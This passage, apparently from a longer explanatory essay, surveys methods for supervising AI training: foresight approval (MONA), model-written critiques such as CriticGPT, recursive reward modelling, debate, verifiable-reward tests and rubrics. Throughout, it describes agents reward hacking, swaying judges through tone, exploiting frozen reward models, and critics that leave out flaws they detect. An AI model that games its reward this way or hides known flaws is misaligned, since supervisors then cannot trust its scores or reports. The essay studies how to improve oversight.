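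A designer can compromise by letting the agent add up rewards over a few steps and relying on approval for the rest. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random noise to the approval to imitate poor foresight. The noisier the approval, the more steps the agent had to look ahead to do the task, but when it looked too far ahead, it started hacking again. Even with a lot of noise, there was some number of steps at which the agent performed well without hacking. The researchers could find that number because they knew what the hack was, which the designer of a real system may not know. Very noisy approval also led to more hacking than no approval.

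A supervisor with poor foresight could wait to see what happens before approving a step. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a copy of the model that stayed fixed during training, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. Hacking returned, because the agent learned to sway the copy through the tone of the summary. They therefore argue that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the supervisor, not on its results.

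They rank six ways of producing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

1. The supervisor predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves steps that would help them.
2. The supervisor predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on.
3. The supervisor asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The supervisor finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment and uses the result.
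5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the supervisor uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment and the supervisor uses the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

The first option limits the agent to plans the supervisor could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. The third can already go wrong, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hints in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward without telling the supervisor how the agent would earn it.

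This advice addresses a different failure from the shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. In those experiments, showing the supervisor a simulated outcome stopped chatbots from making false claims. A false claim about a television takes one step, and MONA would reward it if the supervisor believed it. Simulated outcomes expose the claim, but they also let the agent earn reward from the later effects of what it says. That risk is probably small when a customer buys one product, and larger when an agent's early steps shape many later ones. Farquhar and colleagues would keep foresight approval and use other methods against single-step hacks. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended improving monitoring before turning to MONA, because developers could still detect and correct most hacks.

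In practice, approval would have to come from a learned model, since no supervisor can judge every step. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two models. One predicted whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to the hack. A step's approval score was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

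Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. But an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second model also had to learn from examples of the hack, although MONA is meant for cases where the supervisor doesn't know what the hack looks like.

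## Helping the supervisor judge, or replacing the judgement with a test

A low discount factor keeps an agent out of loops, but it leaves the forecasting to a supervisor who may not know enough to do it. One remedy is to help the supervisor, usually with a language model. The other is to score each answer with an automatic test instead of asking people to judge it.

### Critiques written by a model

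The simplest way to help the supervisor is to have a model list the flaws in the agent's answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model trained to criticise summaries. The model receives a text, a question about it and a summary that answers the question. For example, it might write that a summary of a story's setting should mention that the story takes place in a video game. The supervisor decides which criticisms are right and scores the summary.

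The researchers asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages of about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model. In a third of the summaries, the writer had planted a flaw and tried to make it hard to spot. Unaided readers missed 73% of the planted flaws, and readers with help missed 55%.

The writers of the misleading summaries judged every criticism that readers had made, to check whether the help had simply led readers to accept more criticisms, good and bad. They considered 71% of the criticisms valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Readers with help were also stricter, giving summaries written by the model an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 from readers without help.

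A critic helps the supervisor only if it reports the flaws it detects. If it recognised a copied picture but didn't say so, the supervisor would still approve the copy. Saunders and colleagues measured how well their models could tell flawed answers from sound ones and how well they could describe the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between these two abilities was closing in larger models, which suggests that even the larger ones didn't mention some flaws they could detect.

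### Planting bugs to train a critic

An agent that explains its own work loses points by admitting a flaw. Developers can avoid this conflict by training a separate critic and rewarding it for finding flaws. But someone then has to judge the critic, and that person may not know about the flaws either. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, solved this for computer code by having people create the flaws. They trained a model called CriticGPT as follows:

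1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and writes down what it is. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. Models write several critiques of the program, and the contractor ranks them.
3. RLHF trains the critic on these rankings.

The contractor can recognise a good critique because they planted the bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

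On programs with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some contractors may also have deferred to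 a critique they could not check.

The critic sometimes reports bugs that don't exist, which could lead reviewers to mark down sound programs. Suppose 10% of programs have a serious bug, and the critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 programs, a supervisor who penalised every flagged program would penalise 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones. In the experiments, contractors working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone, but more than contractors working without it. Critiques can therefore save the supervisor from having to find flaws, but the supervisor still has to check that the flaws are real.

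The researchers tested the critic mostly on short programs and didn't train a new agent on the improved scores. They expect better scores to produce better agents, but warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

### Splitting the evaluation into parts

Some work is too large for one person to evaluate even with a list of flaws. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the supervisor score an agent on a harder one. For example, a supervisor training an agent to write a fantasy novel could score the novel after reading reports from assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how each character develops. People can train these assistants by scoring their work directly, because a plot summary is easier to judge than a novel. Once the novel-writing agent is good enough, it could help to evaluate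 something harder.

The supervisor has to trust the assistants, choose the right parts and combine the reports sensibly. Leike and colleagues don't know whether errors would accumulate from one level to the next. If ten assistants each report correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

The list of parts also has to be complete, because training can push any unchecked aspect in an unwanted direction. A supervisor who has never considered that floors might be wet could ask one assistant to time the delivery robot's route and another to measure its energy use, and then approve the short route. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another point out what is missing. This might reveal the wet floor, but only if one of the agents knows that wet floors matter.

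The proposal dates from 2018 and is still largely untested as a whole. McAleese and colleagues regard critiques as its first step, and they don't know when adding another level would help.

### Two models argue and a person decides

A single critic can mislead a supervisor who cannot check its claims. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and respond to each other's arguments over several rounds. The judge reads the exchange and chooses an answer. If training rewards the winner, each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

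Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for an assigned answer whether or not it is correct. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19. Among judges whose beliefs matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after talking to a single adviser.

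Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, deliberately included people with false beliefs. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a question about American policy towards them in the 1970s. About half the participants started with such a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 played the single adviser and both debaters, who each had three turns of at most 100 words per turn.

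| Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of several judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the improvements in the second, fourth and fifth rows are statistically significant. Letting people discuss the debate with one another afterwards did not help, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When judges put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, they were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were this confident.

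These results are encouraging but modest. The study has 507 judgements in five conditions, about 100 in each, so 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the single adviser's group, which gave it more room to improve.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results too. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates in the first experiments did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text. In later ones, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. The later results suggest that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, which is also when direct supervision is most likely to fail.

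The debaters in the 2026 study had not been trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training debaters with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A supervisor with a predictable false belief would be similarly easy to exploit, because a debater could learn to appeal to that belief.

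### Letting a test give the score

A program can compare a calculated result with the known answer, or run code to see whether it works. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used algorithm has the model write several answers to the same question. After the test has given each answer a reward, the algorithm calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

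Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose two of eight answers pass and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If all eight pass or all fail, the test does not distinguish better answers from worse ones.

A reliable test of this kind gives the same program the same score throughout training, whereas a human supervisor may become stricter as the agent improves, give extra points for encouragement, or be swayed by a confident explanation. Because the test runs the program, the score depends on what the program does rather than on what someone expects it to do. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to foresee any consequence that the test measures.

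A test can also replace some of the marking of individual steps, which people find laborious. In a method called Math-Shepherd, a model completes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. If six of eight completions reach it, the step scores 0.75.

### What people still decide

People design these tests and choose what to apply them to. A survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, arranges training methods on a five-level ladder according to what people still have to supply:

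- **L0:** an answer, preference or judgement for every training task.
- **L1:** criteria that a reward model, a written rubric or a language-model judge applies to many answers.
- **L2:** mostly the tasks and environments, because the reward comes from another source, such as the result of a game.
- **L3:** broad goals, limits and starting conditions, because the system generates or selects its own tasks.
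- **L4:** the overall intent, safety limits and independent checks, while the agent, its tasks and its rewards develop together.

Ordinary RLHF combines L0 and L1, because people supply preferences and a reward model then reuses them. Yang and colleagues also put a mathematics problem with a reference answer at L0, because somebody has to supply an answer for every new problem, even though a program does the marking. They describe L4 as an ideal.

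| Test | What people usually supply | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The question and the correct answer | The reference answer is wrong, or the model reaches it by faulty reasoning |
| Test suite for a program | The task and the test cases | An important case is missing |
| Formal proof checker | The theorem, written in a formal language | The formal statement differs from what its author meant |
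| Game or simulator | The rules and the goal | The rules differ from those of the real environment |
| Rubric applied by a model | The criteria, or expert answers to derive them from | A criterion is missing, or the model misapplies one |

Some methods don't even use a reference answer. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards whichever answer is most common. This takes very little effort, but the answer is never checked against anything outside the model. If 60 of 100 attempts give the same wrong answer, training rewards those 60 and penalises any correct ones. Yang and colleagues report that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit the vote among its own answers.

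### Tests repeat their authors' mistakes

A test applies its author's beliefs consistently, including the false ones, so running it again will not reveal the error. Suppose someone writing tests for a calendar program believes that 1900 was a leap year, which it was not, and includes a test that requires the program to accept 29 February 1900. A correct program fails this test, and a program that makes the same mistake as the author passes. If one answer in eight makes this mistake, the formula gives it an advantage of 2.65 and gives each of the seven correct answers −0.38.

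Missing test cases are harder to notice than wrong ones. In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed an inadequate suite of only two simple tests. After training, its programs were better at convincing reviewers but hardly any more correct.

Learned scorers can fail in the same way. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers fully trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real score in the game fell sharply. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and no one was giving new feedback that could correct the model. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

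Designers can also make a test harder to exploit. In one system for training coding agents, the agent sees the results of public tests, but its reward depends on hidden ones. ZeroGUI, which trains agents to use computer programs, has a model judge success from screenshots. The judge doesn't see the agent's claim that it succeeded, and has to reach the same verdict every time it is run. Hidden tests can still be wrong, though, for example if their author misunderstands the rule for leap years.

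Formal proof checkers are among the most reliable tests, because they accept a proof only if it follows strict logical rules. But they check only the formal statement, so if someone translated the theorem incorrectly, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different statement. The checker can also run out of time, which doesn't mean the proof is wrong.

### Rubrics for work without a right answer

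Letters, medical advice and business plans have no answer key, so developers turn a supervisor's standards into a rubric, a written list of criteria. A language model checks each answer against the list, and the results determine the reward. Some systems derive a separate rubric for each question from an expert's answer. Others have a model write the criteria or revise them during training. In the medical system Baichuan M2, a simulated patient talks to the agent over several turns, and a rubric suited to the conversation determines the score.

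A rubric makes the standard explicit, and scores based on it are more consistent than those from many raters with different standards. But it doesn't help the judge foresee consequences, because the judge usually reads only the answer. A judge can check whether a business plan includes a budget, but not whether the business will survive. Adding a simulated outcome, as in the shopping experiments, would help only as far as the simulator is accurate.

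The model that applies the rubric also becomes a supervisor, with its own limitations. Carro and colleagues had both models and people judge their debates. When the model judges were not assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%.

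Debate therefore looks less useful for model judges than for people. But most of the models without assigned beliefs were already right much more often than the people, before or after debate. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, since the researchers made sure that about half of them started with a false belief. For questions like these, a capable model may be the better judge even if arguments don't improve it.

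### Cost, coverage and failure

Helping supervisors improves their judgements but doesn't save them much time. Readers in the summary experiment took slightly longer with the model's criticisms than without them, because they had more flaws to write down. Debate judges had to read up to 600 words before answering one question.

A test takes more work at the start but very little per answer. Suppose a reviewer takes 50 minutes to check a program. Reviewing 1,000 attempts at the same task takes 833 hours, whereas a test suite that takes eight hours to write can score them all. But if each program is for a different task, writing 1,000 test suites takes 8,000 hours. Tests save labour when the agent makes many attempts at each task or when one test works for many tasks, as a proof checker does.

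People who are given help can judge nearly any kind of work, even when nobody has written down the standards. Tests that run something cover much less, mainly mathematics, code, games and computer tasks with a visible result. Rubrics extend automatic scoring to open-ended work, but a person must still use judgement to write the criteria, and a model must use judgement to apply them.

A model's help fails when the model is persuasive but wrong, or when it leaves out a flaw that the supervisor would never find. These errors can be hard to trace, since they vary with the supervisor and the argument. A faulty test makes the same error every time, which is dangerous during training because the agent can learn to rely on that error completely. The consistency also makes the error easier to fix, since correcting one bad test case corrects every later score that depends on it. But someone first has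 to notice the problem, usually by looking at what the agent did instead of at its score. Whoever wrote the calendar test could read the program and still think 29 February 1900 was a valid date, whereas a critic that knew the leap year rule could point out the mistake.
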